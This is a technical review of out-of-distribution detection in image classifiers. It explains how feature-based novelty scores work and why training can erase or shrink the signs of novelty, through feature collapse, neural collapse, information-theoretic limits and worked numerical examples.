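# Novel inputs that look familiar because a network's features ignore what is new about them

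## What a feature-density score measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a source or class absent from the training data. Image classifiers need it because they can only choose among the classes they were trained on. A network trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, or familiar, and all others are called novel.

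The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, treats an input as novel when the network's highest class probability is low. Other detectors use the feature vector one layer earlier, from which the network computes its class probabilities. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued that a classifier can be very confident about an abnormal input just because it lies far from the boundary between two classes. They expected the features to characterise such inputs better. Whether they do depends on what information the features retain after training.

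### From a trained classifier to a verdict

An engineer first trains a classifier on labelled data as usual. Its last layer is a linear map from a vector to class scores, and everything before that layer is the feature map, $z = f(x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18, a common image network, in which $z$ has 512 entries. The engineer then runs the training set through $f$ again and either fits a density to the resulting vectors or stores them all. For a new input $x$, the detector computes $f(x)$ and converts its position relative to the training vectors into a single number, $s(x)$. If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the detector accepts the input as familiar. Otherwise it flags the input as novel.

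The threshold usually comes from familiar data alone. Sun and colleagues typically set it so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. *DR-MPC* (2024), a system that steers a robot among people, instead treats a state as novel if the distance to its k-th nearest stored neighbour exceeds the average distance between successive states in the robot's experience. A simple safety check or fallback policy then takes over.

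A system can also use scores of this kind to decide when to abstain or ask a person. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) suggests deferring novel inputs to an expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) mentions novelty detection as one way for an agent to decide when to hand over control.

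### Four formulas

One approach measures distance to a centroid, a reference point for each class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the usual output layer with a radial basis function, which converts that distance into a number between 0 and 1:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right]$$

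Here $e_c$ is the centroid of class $c$ (a running average of the mapped features of its training examples), $W_c$ is a learned matrix for that class, $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid vector and $\sigma$ is a length scale. The score is the largest $K_c$, which is close to 1 near a centroid and close to 0 far from all of them. This method, DUQ, departs slightly from the order of steps above because it already uses the centroids during training.

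Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keep the ordinary classifier and fit a density afterwards. Each class gets one Gaussian, with the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its training features, and the score is the density of the mixture:

$$q(z) = \sum_c q(c)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where $q(c)$ is the weight of class $c$. They take a high $q(z)$ as grounds for trusting the classifier's own probabilities, and a low one as grounds for distrusting them. Their method (DDU) and DUQ both constrain training so that distances between features keep some relation to distances between inputs. Both are still current: the software library *probly* (2026) includes them.

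The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues is a close relative:

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score $M$ uses only the class nearest to $z$. Apart from a factor of one half and a constant, $M$ is the log density of $z$ under that class's Gaussian. The inverse covariance rescales each direction, so a deviation of a given size affects the score more in directions where the training features vary less.

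Sun and colleagues objected to the Gaussian assumption. They ran a standard test of multivariate normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their own score assumes no shape at all. It scales every feature vector to length one, $\bar z = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)}\rVert$$

A large $r_k$ indicates a novel input, so the method thresholds the score $-r_k$. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used $k = 50$.

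In all four formulas, $x$ appears only inside $f(x)$. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) centre their criticism on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The distance between features does not always show this.

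### Measuring success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

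Suppose twenty familiar inputs lie at distances 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 from the training features, and five novel inputs lie at 4.5, 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The novel input is farther away in 4 + 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 74 of them, so the AUROC is 0.74. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar inputs (95%) and three of the five novel ones, so the FPR@95 is 60%. If the novel input at 18.5 were at 19.5 instead, the AUROC would rise only to 0.75, but the FPR@95 would fall to 40%.

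A score can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR@95. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The bare Mahalanobis formula reached an AUROC of 0.939 but still accepted 45.5% of the house numbers at the 95% setting. Adding a small perturbation of the input and scores from earlier layers cut that to 3.6%. Results also depend heavily on which novel images the tester picks. Sun and colleagues compared scores on one CIFAR-10 network using five novel collections. The nearest-neighbour score accepted 29.15% of novel images on average. The Mahalanobis score accepted 37.94% on average, but only 6% of one collection of scene photographs and 83.5% of another.

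The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which inputs count as "positive". *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, treats familiar inputs as positive, as do Sun and colleagues and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). The next version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats novel inputs as positive, so FPR@95 becomes the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the novel ones. With the original distances above, catching at least 95% of the five novel inputs means catching all five, which takes a threshold low enough to flag sixteen of the twenty familiar inputs. The same detector on the same data then has an FPR@95 of 80% instead of 60%, although its AUROC does not change.

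### Kinds of novelty

A semantic shift brings in new classes, as when the cat-and-dog classifier is shown an airplane. A covariate shift changes an input's appearance but not its correct label, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or cartoons replace photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept inputs with only a covariate shift, since a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. One of their tests, called full-spectrum detection, counts such images as familiar and penalises a detector for flagging them.

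Researchers further divide new classes into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near sets in OpenOOD contain other photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. Yang and colleagues built their near sets to differ from the training data only in class. The far sets also differ plainly in style, which makes them easier to detect. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by meaning, so they separated them by how well existing detectors performed on each set. If detectors do worse on near sets, that is therefore partly a result of how the sets were chosen for ImageNet, but not for CIFAR-10.

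### An attribute that the features leave out

Suppose each training input has two attributes. The task attribute $x_1$ forms two equally large clusters, one per class, centered at −2 and +2, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The nuisance attribute $x_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and is unrelated to the class. A network needs only $x_1$ to classify these inputs, so training for accuracy doesn't require it to preserve $x_2$. Suppose the trained network's only feature is exactly $z = x_1$.

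The input (2, 50) has a second attribute fifty standard deviations from normal values, but its feature is $z = 2$, the centre of a cluster. The table compares this input with an ordinary training input, (1.2, 0.3). The centroid kernel uses $\sigma = 0.5$, and densities are given as natural logarithms.

| Measure | Ordinary input (1.2, 0.3) | Novel input (2, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance in $z$ | 2.56 | 0 |
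| Centroid kernel in $z$ | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Log density of $z$ | −2.20 | −0.92 |
| Log density of $(x_1, x_2)$ | −3.16 | −1,251.84 |

By every measure computed from $z$, the novel input looks more familiar than the ordinary one. The nearest-neighbour distance would give the same ranking, since training features are densest around 2, but only without the scaling to length one, which reduces a single number to its sign. Under a model of both attributes, the novel input looks far less familiar than the ordinary one, almost entirely because of $x_2$, which alone lowers the novel input's log density by 50²/2 = 1,250 units.

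A single input could be an isolated case, but the same problem arises for a whole population of novel inputs with $x_1$ distributed as in training and $x_2$ always near 50. Their features have the same distribution as those of familiar inputs, so any score computed from $z$ has an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR@95 of 95%, while the model of both attributes separates the two populations almost perfectly.

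The example adapts one from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, in which both attributes have mean 0 and variance 1, the sign of $x_1$ determines the label apart from occasional noise, and the odd input is (1, 1000). They ask whether a detector should flag such an input at all, and they do not think the training data can settle the question. If the attributes are medical measurements, a doctor should surely look at an extremely abnormal $x_2$, but if $x_2$ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The benchmarks have the same ambiguity. If $x_2$ represents blur, a detector should accept (2, 50) by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but if $x_2$ is the only sign of an unknown class, the detector should reject it.

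### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term "feature collapse" in the same 2020 paper, for when a network maps out-of-distribution data to in-distribution feature representations. They later describe it more narrowly as several inputs sharing one feature vector, and point out that smoothness doesn't prevent it, since a constant function is perfectly smooth but maps every input to the same output. A figure in their 2021 paper shows two classes as blobs in a plane, with a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squeezes the plane almost onto a line, and a marked point that began well away from both classes ends up on top of one of them.

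In the strict sense, feature collapse means that a novel input and a familiar one have identical features, as (2, 50) and (2, 0) do. Many authors use the term more loosely. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. In two older network designs, the feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped, and they call this feature collapse too. But a density is a single number, so inputs with quite different features can have the same density. In the example above, $z = 1.2$ and $z = 2.8$ lie on opposite sides of a cluster and have practically the same density, even though the values of $z$ are clearly different.

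Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect novel inputs from high-level features. This is right when novel and familiar inputs have identical features, but too strong when only their densities overlap, because a different score might still distinguish them.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a test for the looser kind. The tester picks one meaningful attribute, removes the inputs whose values for it are in the highest or lowest tenth, and retrains the network on the rest. The network passes if at most 2% of the removed inputs land in the interval that holds 98% of the training embeddings. If the tester picked $x_2$ in the two-attribute example, about 98% of the removed inputs would land inside. The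 test covers only attributes that somebody thought to check, and Valentin intends it for those that matter to the task.

Feature collapse is different from neural collapse, which concerns only familiar inputs. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse as the shrinking of each class's training features towards a single point late in training. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), however, uses "feature collapse" to mean this shrinking.

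## How training removes variation from the features

The two-attribute example simply assumed that the trained feature was $z = x_1$. A network's layers do not have to produce such an outcome, but they make it possible, because a layer can lose information about the input and no later layer can get it back. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, write this as a chain of entropies for a network of $L$ layers:

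$$H(x) \ge H(z_0) \ge \dots \ge H(z_{L-2})$$

Here $H$ measures how much a quantity varies over the data, and $z_i$ is the output of hidden layer $i$. If every layer were invertible, all the terms would be equal. Training determines how much variation disappears and what kind. Postels and colleagues consider the ability to ignore task-irrelevant features a strength in a classifier, but warn that it can lead to feature collapse.

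### Directions that the loss leaves alone

In a classifier with $C$ classes, the linear last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row per class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = W^\top (p - e_y)$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The entries of $p - e_y$ always sum to zero, so the gradient lies in a space of at most $C-1$ dimensions. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has 2,048 features. With six classes, at most five directions in its feature space receive any gradient at a given step, and the other 2,043 receive none. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, list this low-rank output layer among the causes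 of lost variation. (Hong Yang, the first author, is not the Yang of OpenOOD.)

Weight decay then pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, so weights keep their size only if the gradient of the loss keeps counteracting the decay. Yang and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and a decay of 0.0005. At a constant learning rate, a weight with no other gradient would lose half its size in about 1,400 updates. The effect is less simple in real networks, because few weights carry nuisance variation alone, learning rates usually fall during training, and normalisation layers can partly undo the shrinkage.

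The linear case is simple enough to solve. Yang and colleagues take an input $x = y\,a + s$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the class, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is a nuisance unrelated to the class. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)$$

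They argue that the best $A$ responds only to $a$, since any other component adds to the penalty and carries no information about the label. If a novel input differs from a familiar one by some $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and the two have the same features.

This assumes that the nuisance is useless for predicting the class, both alone and in combination with the other attributes, which is a stronger condition than independence from the label. For example, if $x_2$ recorded the measurement error in $x_1$, it would be unrelated to the class, but a good classifier would use it to correct $x_1$. When the assumption holds, cross-entropy helps to remove the nuisance, because any of it that reaches the class scores adds noise to them and raises the average loss. Weight decay is needed to remove nuisance variation that is present in the features but doesn't affect the scores.

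### Neural collapse

Neural collapse sets in late in training, when a classifier may label every training image correctly while its loss keeps falling. The features of each class shrink towards a point, and the class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.2 for six classes. The rows of $W$ line up with the class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. In the two-attribute example, complete neural collapse would drop $x_2$ and also remove the spread of $x_1$ within each cluster, leaving just two points.

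In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) measure neural collapse in each layer as the ratio of within-class variance to total variance. They treat a layer as collapsed when the ratio is below 0.2 and use this as a proxy for feature collapse, which they distinguish from neural collapse. The proxy is limited because the ratio uses only familiar inputs, so it can be zero whether novel inputs land on the class means or far from them.

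Neural collapse can accompany better detection of novel inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the strength of neural collapse and detection performance across the layers of a network trained on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The paper also presents a network with a weakly collapsed encoder followed by a strongly collapsed projector. On average, scores based on the encoder accepted 87.62% of novel images as familiar, and scores based on the projector accepted 65.10%.

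This result is limited because the detector used the energy score, which is computed from class scores rather than feature density. Depth also confounds the comparison between layers, since deeper layers separate the classes better for other reasons. And in a small vision transformer, the new method slightly reduced neural collapse relative to the ordinary network, yet the share of novel images accepted fell from 90.17% to 83.16%. Still, a plausible reason for the correlation is that even a small deviation stands out when familiar features form very tight clusters. Neural collapse would then help detection when novel inputs fall outside the clusters but harm it when they fall inside, and the training images alone do not determine which will happen.

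### Invariance on purpose

Engineers also train invariance deliberately. In data augmentation, the training program alters each image at random, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours, and keeps the label. The network must then give the right answer for every altered copy, and the most direct way to do so is to map all the copies to nearly the same features. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR, which learn without labels, explicitly train the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features for different images.

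Whether an alteration is harmless depends on the task. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained on photographs of faces, cars and food with random rotations, flips, crops, colour changes and conversion to grey. These alterations are standard, but a network that has learned to ignore colour is ill-suited to detecting a dish that is unusual only in its colour. Likewise, a medical network trained on rotated scans learns to ignore orientation, which can matter for a diagnosis.

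*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal, Efros and Darrell, 2017) uses a similar design for an agent. Pathak and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching situations that it could not predict. If the agent had to predict raw pixels, leaves moving in the wind would be a permanent source of reward, because nobody can predict their exact motion. So they trained the features on an inverse-dynamics task, in which a network must infer the agent's action from the features of the views before and after it. Leaves do not help with this task, so it does not train the features to represent them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the curiosity reward.

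To test this, Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view in a video game with random noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still learned to reach its goal, while one that predicted pixels did much worse. The reward is a prediction error rather than a density score, but the invariance causes the same problem. An unfamiliar object that the agent cannot affect may add nothing to the reward. This includes objects that can affect the agent, such as an approaching vehicle, if their motion does not help the network infer the agent's action. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover such objects, but the inverse-dynamics task does not directly train the network to represent them.

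### The geometry of single-domain training

The training loss does the least to preserve signs of novelty when all the training data come from a single domain. For example, every image in a collection of colon tissue is a microscope picture of stained tissue. The features that distinguish these pictures from street scenes are the same for every tissue type, so they do not help to tell the types apart. In what Yang and colleagues (2026) call Domain-Sensitivity Collapse, the features shrink into a subspace that separates the classes and become less sensitive to a change of domain.

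Their analysis starts by splitting the covariance of the training features into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\Sigma_{\text{between}}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid y=c\right]}_{\Sigma_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of class $c$, $\mu_c$ its mean and $\mu$ the overall mean. The between-class part has rank at most $C-1$, because the weighted deviations of the class means sum to zero. If the within-class part vanishes, all remaining variation fits in $C-1$ dimensions. The fraction $\rho_{\text{within}} = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ measures how much of the total variance is still within classes.

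The effective rank gives a smoother count of the directions in use. With $\hat\lambda_i$ as the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\right)$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, $r_{\text{eff}} = k$. In the two-attribute example, if the network kept both attributes unchanged, the variances would be 4.25 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, giving an effective rank of 1.63 and a within-class fraction of 0.24. If training shrank $x_2$ to a tenth of its size, the effective rank would fall to 1.02 and the within-class fraction to 0.06, so the features would look one-dimensional even though they still contained $x_2$.

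Yang and colleagues measured these quantities on eight datasets. They held out about a third of the classes in each and trained ResNet-50 on the rest, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

| Collection | Training classes | Training images | Effective rank | Rank ÷ classes | Within-class fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.009 |
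| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| Food (photographs) | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| Tissue (kidney cells) | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 0.072 |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.651 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 0.065 |
| Garbage (waste items) | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 13.17 | 0.772 |
| Rock (rock samples) | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 61.58 | 0.895 |

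In six of the eight, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, out of 2,048 available dimensions. In five of those six, at least 92% of the variance lies between classes. In the sixth, Yoga, 65% of the variance lies within classes, so the remaining variation is confined to a few directions but is mostly not between classes. A low effective rank by itself is therefore weak evidence that only class differences remain.

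Rock and Garbage serve as natural controls. Yang and colleagues attribute their high rank to the variety within each class. If rocks of one type look very different from each other, the network cannot compress them without losing cues it needs to classify them. That may well be right, but Rock and Garbage are also among the three smallest collections. With batches of 256 images and 300 passes through the data, the Colon network received about 55,000 updates and the Rock network only about 1,500. The Rock network may have kept its rank partly because it had less time to lose what it had learned from ImageNet. Training time can't be the whole explanation, because Yoga and Garbage have nearly the same number of images but very different ranks. A cleaner test would use collections of the same size.

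Starting from features learned on varied images does not prevent the loss. All eight networks began with features from ImageNet, and six still ended up with a rank near the number of classes. Yang and colleagues report the same tendency for DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very varied collection of images. As it is fine-tuned on a single domain, its effective rank falls and detection errors tend to rise. With the Mahalanobis score and a threshold that caught 95% of images from other domains, the false alarm rate on familiar images was 1.09% for frozen DINOv2 features and 22.30% for fine-tuned ones. Both networks had the same architecture and starting weights, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the increase.

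### Two theorems about an ideal representation

Two papers from the same group try to show that some loss of this kind is inevitable. Both use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $a$ from learning $b$. It is zero exactly when $a$ and $b$ are independent. A representation $z$ is sufficient for a task $y$ if the input adds nothing about $y$ once $z$ is known, or $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$. Both papers assume that training finds a sufficient representation that minimises the information-bottleneck loss,

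$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

which penalises information about the input and rewards information about the task. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

The label blindness theorem of Yang, Yu and Desell applies to training without labels when the input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training task depends only on $x_1$. The learned representation $z$ then satisfies $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so if the classes a user cares about depend only on $x_2$, the features contain no information about them. A corollary extends this to training on some of those classes and holding out others. For example, a network might learn to recognise different crops of one photograph by the person's face shape and learn nothing about facial expressions. No detector built on its features could then recognise a new expression.

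In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to ordinary classification. The class depends on one part of the input, $x_y$, and an independent part, $x_d$, identifies the domain. All training data come from one domain. They conclude that $I(x_d;z) = 0$, so the features $z$ contain no information about whether the input is a tissue slide or a street scene.

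Both proofs divide representations into those that depend on the task part, the irrelevant part or both, then rule out the last two cases. A shorter argument gives the same result when all quantities are discrete, $z$ is a deterministic function of $x$, and the task label $y$ is a deterministic function of the task part.

1. Since $x$ determines $z$, the first term of the loss, $I(x;z)$, equals $H(z)$.
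2. Sufficiency fixes $I(z;y)$ at $H(y)$, so sufficient representations differ only in $H(z)$.
3. This entropy splits into $H(z) = I(z;y) + H(z \mid y)$. The first part is fixed, and the second cannot fall below zero.
4. The choice $z = y$ makes the second part zero, so every minimiser must do so too. The label then determines $z$.
5. The label depends only on the task part, which is independent of the irrelevant part. So $z$ is independent of the irrelevant part as well.

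Step 4 proves that the ideal representation keeps only the label, which is more than the theorems state. With ten equally common classes, it holds 3.3 bits per image. All familiar images of one class share a single feature vector, which is a discrete counterpart of neural collapse.

### Where the theorems stop

Ordinary training does not minimise this loss. Cross-entropy contains no penalty on $I(x;z)$, and weight decay is at best a rough substitute. Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully, and in the table, within-class variation makes up only 0.9% of the variance for Colon but 89.5% for Rock. The proof can't by itself explain why single-domain training should be worse, because it applies equally to tissue slides and to varied collections like CIFAR-10. In both cases, full compression removes everything except the label. The more likely reason is that the features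 separating airplanes from frogs respond to many visual differences, including ones that also distinguish domains.

To cover partial compression, both papers turn to Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. When familiar and novel inputs are equally common, and $I$ is the number of bits that the features carry about which is which, the error rate $e$ of any detector must satisfy

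$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \ge 1 - I$$

If the features carry 0.1 bits of information about the domain, a detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. Good detection proves that the features carry information about the domain, but poor detection doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may use the information badly. Yang and colleagues state that their experiments do not prove $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

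A more serious gap is that the theorems describe information measured on training data, while Fano's inequality must be applied to a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. In single-domain training, the domain label is constant, so every representation has zero mutual information with it, even one that copies the whole image. The same representation can carry a full bit of information about the domain once novel inputs are included.

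The two-attribute example makes this concrete. Suppose $x_2$ always lies between −6 and 6 in training, and the network computes

$$z = x_1 + \max(0,\, |x_2| - 6)$$

For every training input, $z = x_1$, so the mutual information between $x_2$ and $z$ is zero. But the input (2, 50) has the feature 46, far from both clusters. The extra term was zero on every training input, so nothing in training except weight decay pushed to remove it. Many real networks use units that output zero below some threshold, and such a unit may output zero throughout training but a nonzero value on an extreme input. This can't happen with a linear map, because if it ignores an attribute that varies in training, it ignores that attribute for every input.

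The corollary on label blindness has the same gap. It concludes that the features carry no information about any class, including those the engineer removed before training, but the loss never involved the removed values of $x_2$. Invariance probably extends to a new facial expression, which combines familiar movements of the mouth and eyebrows. There is less reason to expect it for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

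### What remains of the signal

Measurements on real networks suggest that training often shrinks the signs of novelty without erasing them. Yang and colleagues (2026) split each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, which is spanned by the main directions of training variance, and a part outside it. In networks with ordinary cross-entropy training, the outside part was larger on average for novel inputs than for familiar ones in 38 of 40 splits of the data, including 28 of the 30 splits from the six strongly compressed collections. This difference would not exist if the networks had mapped novel inputs exactly onto familiar ones, though individual inputs may still be hard to separate.

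Even if a feature depends only slightly on an attribute, an extreme enough value of that attribute can still make an input stand out. If the network computes $z = x_1 + 0.01\,x_2$, with both attributes distributed as in the original example, the mutual information between $x_2$ and $z$ is below 0.0003 bits. The input (2, 50) has the feature 2.5, which is one standard deviation from the centre of its cluster, so it looks ordinary. Changing $x_2$ to van Amersfoort and colleagues' more extreme value of 1,000 would give a feature of 12, which is twenty standard deviations from the centre, so that input would stand out.

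Inputs from another domain also tend to differ in the attributes that the network uses, so they can look unusual even if it has dropped everything else. Yang, Yu and Desell trained networks with SimCLR on faces, cars or food and used the nearest-neighbour distance to separate those images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with AUROCs between 0.981 and 0.998. The same method reached only 0.520 when the novel images were faces with expressions absent from training.

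## What a score can recover from trained features

Trained features often retain some information about what is new in an input, but a detector can use that information only if its score depends on it. For any given population of novel inputs, the features limit how well any score computed from them can detect those inputs, and many scores perform well below that limit.

### A limit on every score

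A score computed from $z = f(x)$ has the same value for all inputs that share $z$, so a detector can only choose a set $A$ of feature vectors to flag. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar features and $Q$ the distribution of novel ones. The false-alarm rate is then $P(A)$ and the detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance is the largest gap between them that any set can produce:

$$D = \sup_A\, |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

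It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. By definition, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than $D$. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply this to detectors of machine-written text and derive a limit on AUROC, which they credit to earlier work. At a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the detection rate is at most $\alpha + D$ and cannot exceed 1, so

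$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(\alpha + D,\, 1)\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2} + D - \frac{D^2}{2}$$

With $D = 0.1$, the limit is 0.595. The FPR@95 is then at least 85%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects the other 5% and at most 15% of novel inputs.

The $D$ in this formula measures the distance between the two populations' features, not their inputs. Every set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of inputs with the same probability, but many sets of inputs correspond to no set of feature vectors. The features therefore offer fewer ways to tell the populations apart, so computing features from inputs can lower $D$ but never raise it. In the original two-attribute example, where $z = x_1$, $D$ is almost 1 for the inputs and 0 for the features. The limit does not depend on how obvious the novelty is to a person looking at the input.

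Even the best score may not reach the AUROC limit. In the variant with $z = x_1 + 0.01\,x_2$, where an $x_2$ near 50 shifts the feature by one standard deviation, $D = 0.38$ and the limit is 0.81. The best possible score is the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, and its AUROC is 0.76. Chakraborty and colleagues call the limit attainable, but in general this ratio is guaranteed to achieve a gap of $D$ at only one threshold. A density score has an AUROC of only 0.64 because it uses only $P$, and the shift moves some novel features towards the centre of their cluster, where they look more typical.

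The limit applies to one input at a time. If an engineer knows that several inputs share a source, as when someone connects the wrong scanner to a diagnostic system, the detector can pool them. Chakraborty and colleagues show that $D$ for the pooled inputs approaches 1 exponentially as their number grows, provided the inputs are independent and $D$ for a single input is above zero. In the example, pooling ten inputs raises $D$ from 0.38 to 0.89. If training has erased the difference, $D$ stays at 0 however many inputs are pooled.

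Test results also give a lower bound on $D$. Under either convention for FPR@95, $D$ is at least 0.95 minus the FPR@95. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on tissue slides and tested several scores on images from other domains. The table gives their averages and the resulting bounds.

| Score | FPR@95 | $D$ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.7% | 0.243 |
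| Highest class probability | 53.0% | 0.420 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 13.2% | 0.818 |
| Mahalanobis | 12.5% | 0.825 |

All four scores use the same networks, so the bound of 0.825 holds whichever score an engineer chooses. Yang and colleagues cite the 53.0% error as a sign that training discarded domain information, but most of that error comes from the score. A researcher with labelled examples of both populations could look for a higher bound by training an "oracle" classifier on their features.

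### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a density score can fall short of the limit even when its estimate of $P$ is perfect. An invertible change of coordinates $g$ loses no information and leaves $D$ unchanged, but it changes the density:

$$p_{g(Z)}(g(z)) = p_Z(z)\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

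The density falls where $g$ stretches the space and rises where $g$ compresses it. For example, replacing each value of a single normally distributed feature with the fraction of familiar values below it produces a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1. A value that was five standard deviations from the mean then has the same density as the mean. Le Lan and Dinh also construct changes of coordinates that give every point any density they choose, which can reverse the original ranking of points by density.

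They conclude that density-based detection relies on unstated assumptions about which representation is right. Training arranges learned features for classification, not for detecting novelty. This weakens a possible defense of feature density, that learned features are not arbitrary coordinates because training places similar objects close together.

The Mahalanobis distance is less fragile than the nearest-neighbour distance in this respect, because an invertible linear map leaves it unchanged if the engineer re-estimates the means and covariance afterwards. If training only shrinks one direction by a factor of a hundred, the Mahalanobis distance compensates exactly, but differences along that direction barely affect the nearest-neighbour distance.

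### Erased, shrunk and outweighed differences

A detector can miss a difference between familiar and novel inputs because training has erased it from the features or shrunk it to a direction of very low variance, or because variation in irrelevant directions outweighs it in the score. A different score on the same features could detect the difference in the last two cases, but no score on those features can detect it if it has been erased.

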